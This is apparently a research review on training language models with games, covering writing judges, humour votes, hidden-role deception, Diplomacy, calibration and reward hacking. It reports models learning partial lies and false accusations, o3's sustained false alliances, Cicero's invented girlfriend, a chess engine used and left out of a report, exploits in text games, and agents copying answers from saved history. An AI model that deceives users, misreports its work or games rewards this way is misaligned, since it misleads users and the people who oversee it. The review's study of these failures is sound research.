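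*Writer-R1* (Zhao, Zu and colleagues, 2026) made the judge's standards more explicit. For each writing request, a model proposed 15 to 20 criteria, reduced them to between five and eight, and described what writing in each score range should look like. A judge model then used this guide to score the texts. On WritingBench, a model with four billion weights improved from 0.681 to 0.816 after imitating well-scored examples, and to 0.863 after RL, so most of the improvement came before RL. The trained model also received a scoring guide with each test request, so some of the gain may have come from better instructions. Four human experts also scored the trained model higher, at an average of 0.708 compared with 0.546 for the original.

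These three studies give better evidence of improved writing than the Codenames study because their gains are larger and people confirmed them by reading the texts. The studies used different models and tests, so they can't show exactly how much better it is to reward prose directly. A fair comparison would train one copy of a model on Codenames and another on judged prose, then have people read stories from both without knowing which copy wrote them.

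Cost isn't a strong reason to prefer the word game either. Lei and colleagues spent about $609 once to prepare the data, then about $54 on the judge for each training run, plus computing time. The Codenames training also needed a second model to guess from the clues.

### Using votes from a party game

In party games, the reward comes from people. In each round of Cards Against Humanity, a judge called the Card Czar reads out a card with a blank, and the other players each offer a card to fill it. The judge awards a point to the funniest answer. In 2025, Good Start Labs, which also promotes games as training for planning and honesty, partnered with Bad Cards, a similar online game. Duffy said Bad Cards had a million players a month.

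Every said it planned to have models play Bad Cards and use the players' choices to build LOL Arena, a ranking of the funniest models. The ranking would supply labelled data for making future models funnier. Every also argues that humour draws on emotional intelligence and knowledge of the world, so training on it could strengthen other abilities. The announcement offers no test of this further kind of transfer. A search found no published results from LOL Arena.

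People can't vote fast enough to reward a model directly during ordinary RL. The Codenames training used 230 updates with 1,024 responses each, or about 235,000 for one model. A trainer would more likely collect votes first, train a reward model on them, like the one in *RLMR*, and use it to score the jokes.

Individual votes are also noisy. If 55% of people prefer one joke to another, a trainer needs about 400 votes to be reasonably sure which is more popular. A reward model can learn from fewer votes per joke by finding patterns across many jokes, but those patterns may have little to do with wit.

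### How well models predict people's choices

*Cards Against LLMs* (Fettach, Bied and colleagues, 2026) tested how closely models' choices match those of people playing an online version of Cards Against Humanity, in which one person picks the funniest of ten answers to a prompt. Five models judged 4,947 of these rounds: Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4. Each model saw every round twice, with the cards in a different order.

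The models picked the same card as the person in 13% to 18% of rounds, compared with 10% for random guessing, so their choices partly reflected what people find funny. But a simple program that ignored the prompt and always picked the card with the best record among other players matched 19.1%. A more complex program that also used the text of the prompt reached only 19.8%.

A reward model could therefore match these programs at predicting votes just by learning which cards are popular. A language model trained on its scores might then beat all five models in the study without getting any better at finding an answer that suits the prompt.

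The five models agreed with one another more than with people. Pairs of models chose the same card in 21% to 45% of rounds. Some of this agreement comes from preferring the same subjects. Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek chose cards about bodily functions in 31% to 40% of their answers, compared with 21% for people. All five models chose fewer cards about politics or identity than people did.

The order of the cards also affected the models' choices. DeepSeek favoured the third card and Grok the last. When the same ten cards appeared in a new order, the models repeated their earlier choice only 50% to 63% of the time. Fettach and colleagues could predict 36% of Grok's choices from the positions and subjects of the cards, without using the prompt. A trainer who uses a model to judge jokes should therefore at least shuffle the jokes and average several judgements.

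The low match with people doesn't necessarily mean the models have poor taste. The data include only one person's choice per round, so they don't show how often two people would pick the same card. If two players agreed in only a fifth of rounds, 18% would be close to the best possible result. The models also had to name a card without writing out any reasoning, and they knew nothing about the player.

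Duffy gives a much higher figure for Bad Cards, writing in November 2025 that the best model, Grok 4 Fast, picked the card people found funniest 47% of the time. He doesn't say how many cards it chose from. Random picks would be right 10% of the time with ten cards and 50% with two, so his figure can't be compared with the results of Fettach and colleagues. It also describes a model's choices before any training on the game.

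### Learning one judge's taste

People who play Cards Against Humanity often choose answers to suit the judge. Winter and Lakhany (2026), in *Cross-Model Humor Preference Modeling with Cards Against Humanity*, tested whether a model can do this when the judge is another model. GPT-4o was the judge and Claude Opus 4.5 the player. They used the family edition, with two answers to each prompt, and kept only 244 cases in which the two models consistently preferred different answers. They set aside 97 as examples and tested on the other 147.

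| What Claude was told | Matches with GPT-4o's choice (%) |
|---|---|
| Choose the funnier answer | 0.7 |
| Choose what the judge would prefer | 19.0 |
| The judge is GPT-4o | 25.9 |
| The judge's 97 earlier choices | 72.8 |
| The earlier choices, with the judge's reasons | 82.3 |

Guessing would match the judge half the time, so knowing the judge's name helped little, while examples helped a lot. Winter and Lakhany suggest that the reasons helped further because Claude could apply them to new jokes.

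Claude could have succeeded at this test in a simpler way, by always choosing the answer it found less funny. Because the two models disagreed in every case, this would have matched GPT-4o's choice 99.3% of the time. All 97 examples followed the same pattern, so Claude may have noticed it. The examples and the test also used the same 32 answer cards, so Claude could have learned which cards GPT-4o liked. Including cases where the models agreed and using new cards for the test would rule out both shortcuts.

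This experiment shows that a model can adapt to a judge from examples in its prompt. It isn't evidence about training, because Claude's weights did not change. Someone who wants jokes for a known audience could try prompting with examples before paying for RL.

### Choosing a joke and writing one

In Cards Against Humanity, players choose from jokes someone else has written. A model trained on their votes would practise recognising good jokes but not writing them. Recognition could still help if the model wrote several jokes and picked the best, but at least one of them would have to be funny.

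A test of joke writing has to have the model write its own jokes. MWAHAHA, a competition held in 2025 and 2026, asked computer systems to write jokes based on a context such as a news headline. Members of the public and paid raters compared jokes from two systems at a time, and the organisers combined the votes into a ranking. Using headlines that the model has not seen in training makes it harder to succeed by remembering popular answers.

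Some researchers already train models to write or rank jokes, but not on votes from party games. *HumorGen* (2026) describes a model that learned from jokes ranked by other language models. It first imitated the highest-ranked jokes, then trained on pairs of jokes to make the better one more likely and the worse one less likely. This avoids the need for human votes, but the findings of Fettach's team suggest a risk. If the ranking models share a taste that people don't, training will strengthen that taste.

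*lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (2026), a paper on work for the MWAHAHA competition, used human votes from Reddit as one of three sources for models that predict which joke people prefer. It treats the votes as noisy because a joke's score also depends on when it was posted and how many people saw it. A party game avoids some of this noise by showing the judge all the answers together, but each answer is then compared only with the few others in that round.

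### Pleasing one crowd

Votes measure only what the voters find funny. The players in the data Fettach's team used were mostly Western and had chosen a game known for its offensive answers. A model trained on their votes might learn that crude or shocking answers do well, which would help little with a wedding speech or a children's book. Fettach and colleagues found no clear differences in how well the models matched various demographic groups, but they had data on only 824 identifiable players, too few to detect small differences.

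A trainer could test whether votes from Bad Cards make a model funnier by having the trained and untrained versions write jokes on new subjects, then asking people who don't play the game to vote on them without knowing which version wrote which. Comparing the trained version with a third copy, rewarded only for choosing cards that are popular regardless of the prompt, would show whether it had learned more than which cards are popular. If the trained version won among Bad Cards players but not among other people, it would have learned those players' taste.

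## Do games make models more honest or more deceptive?

Good Start Labs lists honesty among the things games can teach a model, yet many of its games reward players for misleading one another. The best evidence on the effect of such training comes from one study of hidden-role games. When the model trained in that study later acted as an assistant, it told fewer outright lies but concealed and evaded more, and it was not truthful more often after RL than before.

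### Bluffs and lies

A model could bluff in games and never lie to a user, just as many people bluff in games but are honest outside them. A poker player who bets heavily on a weak hand, or a Werewolf player who falsely claims to be a villager, misleads people who have agreed to play a game that involves deception. A customer who asks an assistant whether a bag has any faults has made no such agreement, and may lose money by believing a false answer.

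Training might blur this distinction because the same weights produce both kinds of answer. When a false claim helps to win a game, RL makes both the claim and the reasoning behind it more likely. According to Cheng and colleagues' account of how RL's effects spread, the effect on other tasks depends on how similar the model's representations of those tasks are to its representation of the game. If the model represents "I am a villager" as a move in a game, its answers to customers may not change. If it represents the claim as hiding a fact that would hurt its own side, it could also hide such facts in a sales conversation, where it has a side too.

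Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, argue that deception carries little risk when the participants know about it, but that the same methods of building false trust could be used for fraud or identity theft. They rely on a review of 18 papers and report no experiment of their own. They worry mainly that people will reuse the methods, which is a different risk from a model learning to deceive in training and then doing so in other settings without anyone intending it.

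A model can also deceive without saying anything false. *WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025), a test based on the game Werewolf, distinguishes four kinds of deception: leaving out relevant facts, distorting true ones, diverting attention and making things up. A test that counts only false statements would miss the first three.

### How the rules decide what pays

Whether a game rewards honesty depends on the player's role. Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, show this with Mini-Mafia, a small version of Werewolf. After the first night, three players remain: a mafioso, a detective who knows who the mafioso is, and a villager who knows nothing. They talk for two rounds and vote to arrest someone. The mafioso wins by escaping arrest, with a probability p that approximately follows

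log(p / (1 − p)) = v(m − d)

Here m measures how well the mafioso deceives, d how well the detective gets the truth across, and v how strongly the villager responds to the difference between m and d. If v is 1 and m exceeds d by 1, the mafioso wins about 73% of the time. If the detective improves until d equals m, the mafioso's win rate falls to 50%. Training a model as the mafioso would therefore reward better deception, and training it as the detective would reward telling the truth convincingly.

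Costa and Vicente ran 14,000 games with ten existing models. When playing detective, GPT-5 Mini revealed its role in the first round 99.8% of the time, while Llama 3.1 8B never revealed it at all in 69.9% of its games. A model like Llama could gain a lot from learning to share its information.

Trainers can also reward deception more directly. In *Multi-agent KTO*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on Werewolf by labelling individual speeches and actions as desirable or unacceptable. They generally treated a speech as poor if the other players then voted the speaker out, so the training favoured whatever story kept a werewolf in the game. Their fine-tuning data included expert tips on impersonating the Seer, a villager who can check other players' identities. They also had GPT-4o check speeches against the facts of the game, which discourages confused claims but doesn't make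 a werewolf honest. The model won 12 of 20 games against experienced human players, including 7 of 10 as the werewolves.

Honesty can be a good strategy even in Diplomacy if the other players punish broken promises. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* describes agents that agree on joint plans through a formal protocol. Agents that broke their agreements gained an advantage over those that kept them, but the advantage shrank sharply when the others retaliated. A trainer who wants Diplomacy to teach honesty would therefore need opponents that remember broken agreements and retaliate.

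### Training on three hidden-role games

In November 2026, He and colleagues published the most complete test of what such rewards teach. They trained Qwen3 models on three of the 22 social games in the SocialGym collection. In Werewolves, two werewolves hide among four villagers. In Undercover, four players share a secret word, such as "vacuum cleaner", and two others have a related one, such as "lawn mower". In Insider, one player secretly knows the word that the rest are trying to guess.

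They kept three games for testing. In Spyfall, a spy tries to pass as someone who knows a secret location. In Resistance, two spies sabotage missions. In Chameleon, one player has to give a plausible clue to a word that only the others know.

The models first imitated winning players, then learned by RL in one seat at a time against Gemma-3-27B. Winning or losing was the only reward, apart from a penalty for unreadable replies, so no judge rewarded honesty or social skill. The win rates against Gemma, in percent, are:

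| Model and games | Untrained | After imitation | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion weights, trained games | 29.2 | 48.9 | 80.8 |
| 1.7 billion, held-out games | 19.7 | 32.5 | 36.7 |
| 4 billion, trained games | 33.3 | 56.7 | 81.1 |
| 4 billion, held-out games | 38.6 | 39.7 | 54.4 |
| 32 billion, trained games | 42.2 | 61.4 | 82.2 |
| 32 billion, held-out games | 45.8 | 48.3 | 55.6 |

For the four-billion-weight model, imitation produced about half the gain on the trained games but almost none of the gain on the held-out ones. Giving the untrained model a strategy guide written by GPT-5 raised its scores only to 41.7% and 42.8%. Repeated runs did not match the 54.4%.

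All six games are of the same type, so they test fairly near transfer. In a tournament of 17 more varied games, most of the improvement came from hidden-role games. The smallest and largest models also got better at bargaining. No model improved significantly at the games classed as bluffing, so practice at concealment evidently didn't make them better bluffers in general.

RL helped the majority side, which has to find the hidden players, even against Qwen3.8-27B, an opponent it had not faced in training. The hidden side's win rate rose from 51.9% to 74.4% against Gemma but stayed at 37.5% against Qwen3.8-27B.

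A likely explanation is that deception has to fool a particular listener, while players who pool true information benefit no matter who is hiding. But in these tests the model controlled its whole team, so the majority players also shared habits, such as following one another's votes. Those habits might help much less when the model plays with people or unfamiliar models.

### What the players said

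To find out how the model won, He and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5.5 label its speeches without knowing which stage of training they came from. Some results for the four-billion-weight model, in percent:

| Behaviour | Untrained | After imitation | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority votes for a hidden player, trained games | 41 | 63 | 82 |
| Majority votes for a hidden player, held-out games | 38 | 47 | 64 |
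| Majority speeches that cite evidence | 22 | 14 | 19 |
| Hidden-side speeches that accuse a known innocent | 17 | 22 | 34 |
| Hidden-side speeches that state a known falsehood | 20 | 13 | 8 |

The majority side learned to share information and act on it. During RL in Werewolves, the proportion of the Seer's speeches that announced a finding rose from 35% to 63%, and the proportion of rounds in which the villagers voted unanimously rose from 35% to 64%.

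The evidence that the models also learned to check facts is weaker. RL raised the share of speeches citing evidence from 14% to 19%, but the untrained model cited evidence in 22%. He and colleagues also reread a sample of these labels and judged only about three in four to be correct. The clearest improvement was in Spyfall, where the share rose from 1% to 21%.

Some of the coordination was just copying. In one game of Werewolves, the Seer said that two players were pushing the group to target Shirley. The other three villagers, including Shirley, repeated the speech almost word for word, so Shirley referred to herself by name. They voted out a werewolf and won, so the reward reinforced the copying. After RL, 43% of the model's speeches were near-copies of earlier ones, up from 19%.

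The majority side also sometimes wins by withholding information. In Spyfall, its players have to show that they know the location without revealing it to the spy. They named it in 38% of speeches before training and 8% after RL. The games reward sharing useful information with the right people, which sometimes means keeping it from others.

The hidden players told fewer checkable falsehoods but more often accused people they knew to be innocent. This is a sensible strategy, because other players can check a claim about a past vote against the game's record but can't easily refute a suspicion. It isn't more honest, since the speaker doesn't believe the accusation. The falsehood figures also exclude Undercover, where hidden players passed off the other side's word as their own in half of their speeches after RL.

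Labelling each statement is still better than counting everything a werewolf says as deceptive. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tells of a Lying Machine*, point out that a werewolf may state facts and a villager may be mistaken. In 150 Chinese games of Werewolf, they found that werewolves used more words expressing certainty, and more expressing uncertainty, than villagers did. He and colleagues gave the labelling model each player's private information, so it could distinguish a mistake from a lie.

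### The same model as an assistant

He and colleagues then tested whether these habits reached conversations outside games. They used AI-LieDar, a set of dialogues in which an assistant has an incentive to conceal bad news, such as a fault in a product. GPT-6-Luna played the human and judged the assistant's behaviour. The results for 290 dialogues, in percent, are:

| Stage of training | Truthful | Partial lie | Outright falsehood |
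|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 15.5 | 22.4 | 62.1 |
| After imitation | 26.2 | 27.2 | 46.6 |
| After 180 updates of RL | 20.8 | 39.1 | 40.1 |
| After 240 updates of RL | 23.9 | 45.3 | 30.8 |

By the end of RL, the model told half as many outright falsehoods as the untrained model, but twice as many partial lies, in which it concealed the problem or gave an evasive answer. It was still misleading in about three quarters of the dialogues. The shift from falsehoods to partial lies resembles the change in the hidden players, who also moved away from claims that others could easily disprove.

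This could be an improvement if the customer asks another question, which may be more likely after an evasive reply than after a flat denial. But a partial lie is harder to detect, and the assistant's owner may have more trouble proving that it misled anyone.

The whole rise in truthful answers came from fine-tuning the model to imitate turns by GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o and Gemma-3-27B, before any RL. The untrained model might say it was confident there were no known issues, while the fine-tuned one mentioned a faulty zip. The smaller model may have picked up the other models' general manner as well as their tactics. Its replies also became about half as long.

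RL reduced outright falsehoods by 15.9 points between the end of imitation and 240 updates (95% interval 9.3 to 22.5). Changes in truthful answers during RL were too small to distinguish from chance. The final checkpoint came after the model's play in held-out games had peaked. The model took no action on about 4% of its turns after RL, compared with 0.1% before, so some of its behaviour may reflect less reliable conversation more than a change in honesty.

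The study can't show which part of the games caused these changes, because the same model learned to play both sides. He and colleagues could train one copy only as the majority and another only as the hidden side, then give both the AI-LieDar test. If the hidden-side copy deceived customers more often than the majority copy, that would be much better evidence than the current results that learning to bluff in games leads a model to lie elsewhere. A third copy trained on mathematics would show whether RL without bluffing has a similar effect.

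### Cicero's promises

The argument over honesty in game-playing AI began with Cicero, a Diplomacy system that Meta released in 2022. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues describe it in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*. A planning system chose moves for Cicero and its partner, and a separate language model wrote messages to fit them, which should make the messages honest about the current plan. Across 40 online games, Cicero ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than once.

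Observers at first described Cicero as unusually honest. *Human-level full-press Diplomacy (some bare facts)*, a blog post about the release, says it was apparently more honest than most human players, citing Andrew Goff, a three-time Diplomacy world champion who also helped develop the system. However, USC ICT's *AI learns the art of Diplomacy* says experts found about 10% of Cicero's messages inconsistent with its plan or the state of the game.

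Park and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, went further and accused Cicero of planned deception. They found games in which it promised an alliance and then attacked, and one in which it pretended to have a girlfriend. False alliances are an ordinary part of Diplomacy, but the girlfriend claim is closer to lying to a user, because it misled a person about who was playing. A later blog post, *We need to talk about Cicero*, notes that Meta's original article mentioned none of these deceptions.

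In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) studied the question using 24 new games between Cicero and people, 20 of which Cicero won. Before each round of negotiation, they recorded what every player intended to do. They then used a program to extract promised moves from the messages and compared these moves with the final orders.

Cicero broke a commitment to a person in 0.76% of its messages, while people broke commitments to one another in 1.5% of theirs. Yet human players suspected a lie in 14.4% of Cicero's messages and only 7.1% of other people's. They knew a computer was taking part and often identified it, which may have made them more suspicious.

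These results suggest that Cicero kept its word more often than people did, but the measurement is rough. Only 51% of the broken commitments that the program reported were real, and it missed 29% of the real ones in the messages the researchers checked. It also counted a commitment as broken if a player changed plans without telling anyone, so a promise from Cicero could match its plan when it was sent and still prove false later. Because the program looked only at moves, it would have missed the invented girlfriend.

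So both sides of the dispute can be right. Cicero kept its promises about moves more often than its human opponents did, but it wasn't reliably honest. It was also built to keep its messages consistent with its plans, so its record doesn't show what it would have learned from rewards for winning alone.

### Betrayal in AI Diplomacy

The AI Diplomacy matches of 2025 used general-purpose models without training them on the game. Every's *Would Your LLM Ever Lie to You* (2025) describes OpenAI's o3 keeping up false alliances for dozens of turns before attacking. Anthropic's Claude models tended to prefer peace even when it meant defeat. The makers wrote on Product Hunt's *AI Diplomacy* page that Claude 4 Opus "refused to betray anyone". Others have retold this as a refusal to lie, which is a stronger claim because a player can mislead others without attacking an ally.

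Duffy and colleagues later measured how often four models, not including Claude, broke their promises. Each model played eight games as France. One copy of GPT-4o identified the model's promises, and another checked whether its next orders kept them. The rate of broken promises ranged from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51% for Kimi-K2.

Some of these broken promises may have been mistakes. The models broke 66% to 76% of their promises to support another unit, but only 10% to 30% of their promises to stay neutral. Staying neutral usually requires doing nothing, while supporting a unit requires a correctly written order, and Duffy and colleagues found that models often got such orders wrong. The judges were also imperfect. In a check of 50 messages, they agreed 84% of the time, which is only moderate agreement after accounting for chance.

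In another Diplomacy experiment, they put Turkey in a position where every other country regarded it as an enemy, then told the model playing it to improve relations by a particular method. Mistral-Small, a small model, played the other countries. Lies and apologies worked considerably better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. A command from a fake administrator worked at least as often and improved relations far more. Training that rewarded victory against this opponent might therefore reinforce lying more than fair argument.

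The matches in Every's *AI Diplomacy* measured how existing models behaved with certain instructions and opponents. They didn't change any model's weights, although Every describes the most successful models as having "learned to lie, deceive, and betray". Kimi-K2, for example, was aggressive towards weak opponents and much more restrained against strong ones. Claude's peacefulness might reflect its training in honesty, a general tendency to cooperate or simply poor strategy.

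Every nevertheless calls Diplomacy an ideal source of data on alignment and deception, because it has models "lie, cheat, and betray each other". Such data could help train a lie detector or reward kept promises, but it could equally teach a model to betray at the right moment. In its documented Diplomacy run, Good Start Labs gave rewards for territory and for sending messages, true or not. To show an effect on honesty, the company would have to give models a test such as AI-LieDar before and after training.

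### Rewarding accurate confidence

A designer can also build a game in which honesty is the winning strategy. One way is to have the model give a probability for its answer and score it with a proper scoring rule, under which it gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it believes. When a model instead gets 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, as in ordinary question-answering, it loses nothing by guessing and sounding certain.

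The Brier score is a common example. If a player states a probability q of being right, the penalty is (1 − q)² when the answer is right and q² when it is wrong. Suppose the player is 70% sure. Saying 70% gives a penalty of 0.09 or 0.49, and the expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Claiming certainty gives 0 or 1, for an expected penalty of 0.30. Being too modest doesn't help either, since saying 50% costs 0.25. In general, if p is the player's real confidence, the expected penalty is

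p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when q equals p. The second term doesn't depend on what the player says.

On its own, this rule would let a model escape any penalty by giving a deliberately wrong answer and reporting 0% confidence. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) prevent this by subtracting the Brier penalty from the usual reward for a right answer. A model with a 70% chance of being right that reports 70% confidence then has an expected reward of 0.70 − 0.21 = 0.49, while a deliberately wrong answer earns at most zero. In their experiments, the combined reward made models' stated confidence more accurate without reducing the number of right answers, on both familiar and new types of question. Ordinary RL made stated confidence less accurate.

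*Rewarding Doubt* (Stangel et al., 2025) treats training as a betting game. The model answers a factual question and states its confidence, and its reward follows a logarithmic rule that punishes misplaced certainty more severely than the Brier score does. A model that is 70% sure can expect a penalty of about 0.61 if it says 70% and 1.39 if it says 99%. Training made the models' stated confidence more accurate, and the improvement carried over to new tasks without further training.

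These experiments provide better evidence of transfer than the Diplomacy matches, because they use a directly relevant measure to compare models before and after training. But accurate confidence is only part of honesty, since a shop assistant can know exactly how likely a zip is to break and still not tell the customer.

A scoring rule also stops working if the player gains more from exaggerating than the rule takes away. For the player who is 70% sure, claiming certainty adds only 0.09 to the expected Brier penalty. If the claim also wins a sale worth more than 0.09 on the same scale, exaggerating is again the better strategy. The training experiments gave the model no conflicting goal, so they don't show how it would behave with one.

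### Provers and verifiers

Prover-verifier games reward a model for making its answer easy to check, whereas scoring rules reward it for knowing how reliable the answer is. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) tested prover-verifier games on school mathematics problems with known answers.

A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A larger model, the prover, wrote the solutions. It was rewarded for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its helpful role and wrong ones in its sneaky role. The verifier then trained on the new solutions, including the deceptive ones, and the cycle repeated.

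Over repeated rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful solutions became more accurate. People with only a short time to check each solution also judged the helpful ones more accurately as the models' training went on, so the benefit extended beyond the verifier that the prover had practised against. The hidden players in SocialGym had shown no such transfer to a new opponent.

The sneaky prover's skill also transferred, and the same people became worse at spotting its mistakes. This method therefore produces a more convincing deceiver along with a clearer explainer, and the trainer has to make sure that only the helpful one reaches users. The clearer explainer was also less accurate than a model trained only to give correct answers.

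Like scoring rules, the method needs problems with known answers. Without them, the trainer can't tell which convincing solutions to reward. Many of the cases in which people worry about honesty, such as an assistant describing its own company's product, have no answer key. A trainer could still test whether honesty learned in training carries over to these cases by running AI-LieDar on three copies of one model, one trained with a scoring rule, one trained as a helpful prover and one trained on ordinary mathematics.

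## What goes wrong when a model is optimised for the game itself?

A model's game score can rise because the model is learning things that hold only in that game, or because it has found a way to earn points that the designer didn't intend. In either case, a trainer would normally take the rising score as a sign that training is working. Models that learned to cheat on coding tasks have sometimes gone on to misbehave in other settings, and learning to cheat at games could have the same effect.

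### When more training makes a model worse elsewhere

RL reinforces whatever wins the training games. At first, this includes habits that help in many games, such as pooling information before a vote. Once a model has those habits, most of the remaining wins may depend on narrower tricks, such as using phrases that persuade one particular opponent. A skill that doesn't help win the training games earns no reward, so later updates can erode it without lowering the score.

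He and colleagues saw this happen with the four-billion-weight model that they trained on hidden-role games. Its win rates against Gemma-3-27B, in percent, were:

| Run | Updates | Games played during RL | Trained games | Held-out games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of RL | 0 | 0 | 56.7 | 39.7 |
| Main run | 180 | 51,840 | 81.1 | 54.4 |
| Main run | 240 | 69,120 | 85.6 | 44.7 |
| Repeat run | 180 | 51,840 | 81.4 | 38.1 |
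| Ten lighter runs, average | 240 | 34,560 each | 75.0 | 45.8 |

In its last 60 updates, the main run gained 4.5 points on the trained games and lost 9.7 on the held-out ones. The repeat run reached 51.4% on the held-out games after 60 updates, then fell slightly below its starting point.

In the main run, the model won 35 fewer of its 360 held-out games at 240 updates than at 180. The drop came from two roles. As a spy in Resistance, it won 27 of 60 games, down from 52, and as the Chameleon it won 40, down from 58. Together that is 43 fewer wins, so the model won eight more games in the other held-out roles combined.

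The spies had partly stopped doing their job, sabotaging 98% of their missions at 180 updates but 60% at 240. A caught Chameleon can still win by naming the secret word, and the model's success at this fell from 92% to 37%. In one game it wrote that it needed to eat some cheese, then guessed "moo", its own earlier clue.

A trainer who watched only the game score and a judge model's rating of how believable the players were would have seen both improve. The rating rose from 6.0 to 6.5 out of 10 over the same 60 updates, because the model copied other players' speeches less. The collapse in SPIRAL was easier to notice, because the model's written reasoning almost disappeared.

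Other signs did point to the problem. In the trained games, the share of speeches that reused a stock phrase from another game, such as "I'm leaning toward" followed by a name, rose from 9% at the start of RL to 18% after 240 updates. In the held-out games, the share of unusable actions rose from 5.9% to 8.7% over the last 60 updates, while the final share in the trained games was 1.7%. The stock phrases can't have caused the losses directly, because the share of speeches containing them stayed below 2% in the held-out games.

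### Choosing when to stop

The score on the trained games doesn't show when to stop training. After 180 updates, the main run and its repeat had almost the same score on the trained games but were 16 points apart on the held-out ones. Stopping after a fixed number of updates doesn't work either, because one run was still strong at 180 updates and the other had peaked much earlier.

The ten lighter runs showed no such decline. Their average on the held-out games was 45.2% at 180 updates and 45.8% at 240. But each update used half as many games as in the main run, so by the end the lighter runs had used fewer games than the main run had at its best checkpoint. They may have stopped before a decline began.

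The trainer therefore has to test the model on other games during training, and these should be different from the games in the final test. He and colleagues used the same three held-out games for both. They acknowledge that separate validation games would have been better. The 54.4% probably overestimates what the recipe achieves. The lighter runs, all tested at a fixed point in training, suggest a gain of about six points over the score at the start of RL.

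Each update in the main run used 288 games, so testing the model on 360 validation games after every 20 updates would add only about 6% to the number of games. At a win rate near 50%, such a test has a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a ten-point fall but not a three-point one.

The validation tasks should also resemble the work the trainer cares about. Testing on another hidden-role game can show when a model is getting worse at hidden-role games, but it could get worse at customer support earlier or later. Stopping training at the right time only preserves what the model has already learned. To teach it more skills that transfer to other tasks, He and colleagues suggest training on a wider range of games and opponents.

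### Points for the wrong thing

In the SocialGym games, the model won by playing the game. A model can also earn reward in a way the designer did not intend, which is called reward hacking. The standard example is an agent that OpenAI trained in 2016 to play a boat-racing game. OpenAI wanted it to finish the race, but the game gave points for hitting targets along the course. The agent learned to drive in circles, hitting the same targets each time they reappeared, instead of finishing the race.

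Suppose finishing such a race takes a minute and earns 100 points, plus 10 for each of five targets on the way. A boat that finishes earns 150 points in that minute, while one that circles and hits three targets every five seconds earns 360. The reward is the only information about the goal in the policy gradient, so training makes circling more likely, even though a person would easily see that the boat should be racing.

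Language models can fall into similar loops. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned a set of small grid games into text. Each game has an observed reward, which the agent receives, and a hidden one, which measures what the designer wanted. In Boat Race, the agent gets points for entering squares marked with arrows, but the designer wants it to complete laps. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini sometimes stepped onto one arrow square and back again until the episode ended. In one game, it wrote in its reasoning that it had been going back and forth, but it kept doing so.

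With this loop, GPT-5-mini averaged an observed reward of only 9.43, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and averaged 24.07. GPT-5-mini seems to have stuck with the first thing that earned points, which is less alarming than working out how to beat the scoring. The prompts also didn't state the goal. When Çağatan and Zhao told another Qwen model to complete laps, its average hidden reward rose from −9.06 to 21.96, still well below the 48.42 that Qwen3-235B-Thinking achieved without being told.

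Tomato Watering is a clearer case of reward hacking. The agent is supposed to water tomatoes, but the observed reward counts every tomato that looks watered, and the agent can make them all look watered by stepping on a bucket. GPT-5-mini averaged 13.26 on the observed reward and 3.41 on the hidden one.

Çağatan and Zhao then trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights on some of these games. RL raised the observed reward and widened the gap between it and the hidden reward. The models could already earn some points at the start, so they settled on their first successful strategy before discovering the intended one. Using larger models, assigning credit more finely to individual moves and prompting the models to explore did not solve the problem.

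A real trainer has no hidden reward to compare with, because if one could be calculated, it would be the better thing to reward. The trainer has to watch recorded games, or occasionally measure the desired result by a slower method, such as asking people to judge a sample.

### Unclear rules and tempting shortcuts

It isn't always clear whether a model has cheated. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told GPT-6 Astra that it was taking a test of "your ability to play chess" against a strong program. Astra used a chess engine in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one, and never mentioned the engine in its final report. Hoang then added that "own ability" means what the player can work out by its own reasoning. Astra didn't use the engine in the next five games, and lost.

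A model that its developer has trained to use tools could reasonably count them as part of its ability, although leaving the engine out of the report looks bad. Hoang's definition clarified a vague instruction, but training might teach the model to ignore the definition. If using the engine wins games and only wins are rewarded, RL will reinforce using it whatever the prompt says.

Instructions not to cheat don't always work, even when a model isn't being trained on the game. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) put exploits that a program could detect into text games and tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Telling the models to obey the rules reduced cheating but did not end it. Most models cheated more as the games got harder. Models that kept their memory between games tended to keep cheating once they had started.

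Difficulty matters for training because trainers deliberately keep games hard. When a model rarely beats its opponent, honest play brings little reward, so an exploit becomes more valuable. A weak model facing a strong fixed opponent may therefore be especially likely to learn the exploit first.

### Removing the loophole

One way to prevent loops is to reward changes in progress. Let Φ(s) measure how far the player has got in situation s, for example the distance along a race track, including completed laps. The reward for a move from s to s′ is

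r = Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

A step forward earns one point and a step back loses one, so going back and forth earns nothing. Over a whole game, the points add up to the final progress minus the starting progress.

In the documented Diplomacy run, the penalty for losing a supply centre equals the reward for capturing one, so France can't gain by losing and recapturing the same centre. The rewards for each message and for holding territory have no matching penalties. France receives 1.4 points per phase for holding territory while it has ten centres. The model could therefore score more by prolonging the game, unless an early victory earns enough points to compensate.

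The designer also has to keep the answers out of the model's reach. *Maco-RL* (2026), which trained coding agents, describes how models found the correct code in a project's saved history or in leftover copies and pasted it in instead of solving the problem. The trainers deleted these sources and protected the test files from changes. A game program needs similar care if the model can run code, since a model that could read the opponent's cards from a file would not need to learn poker.

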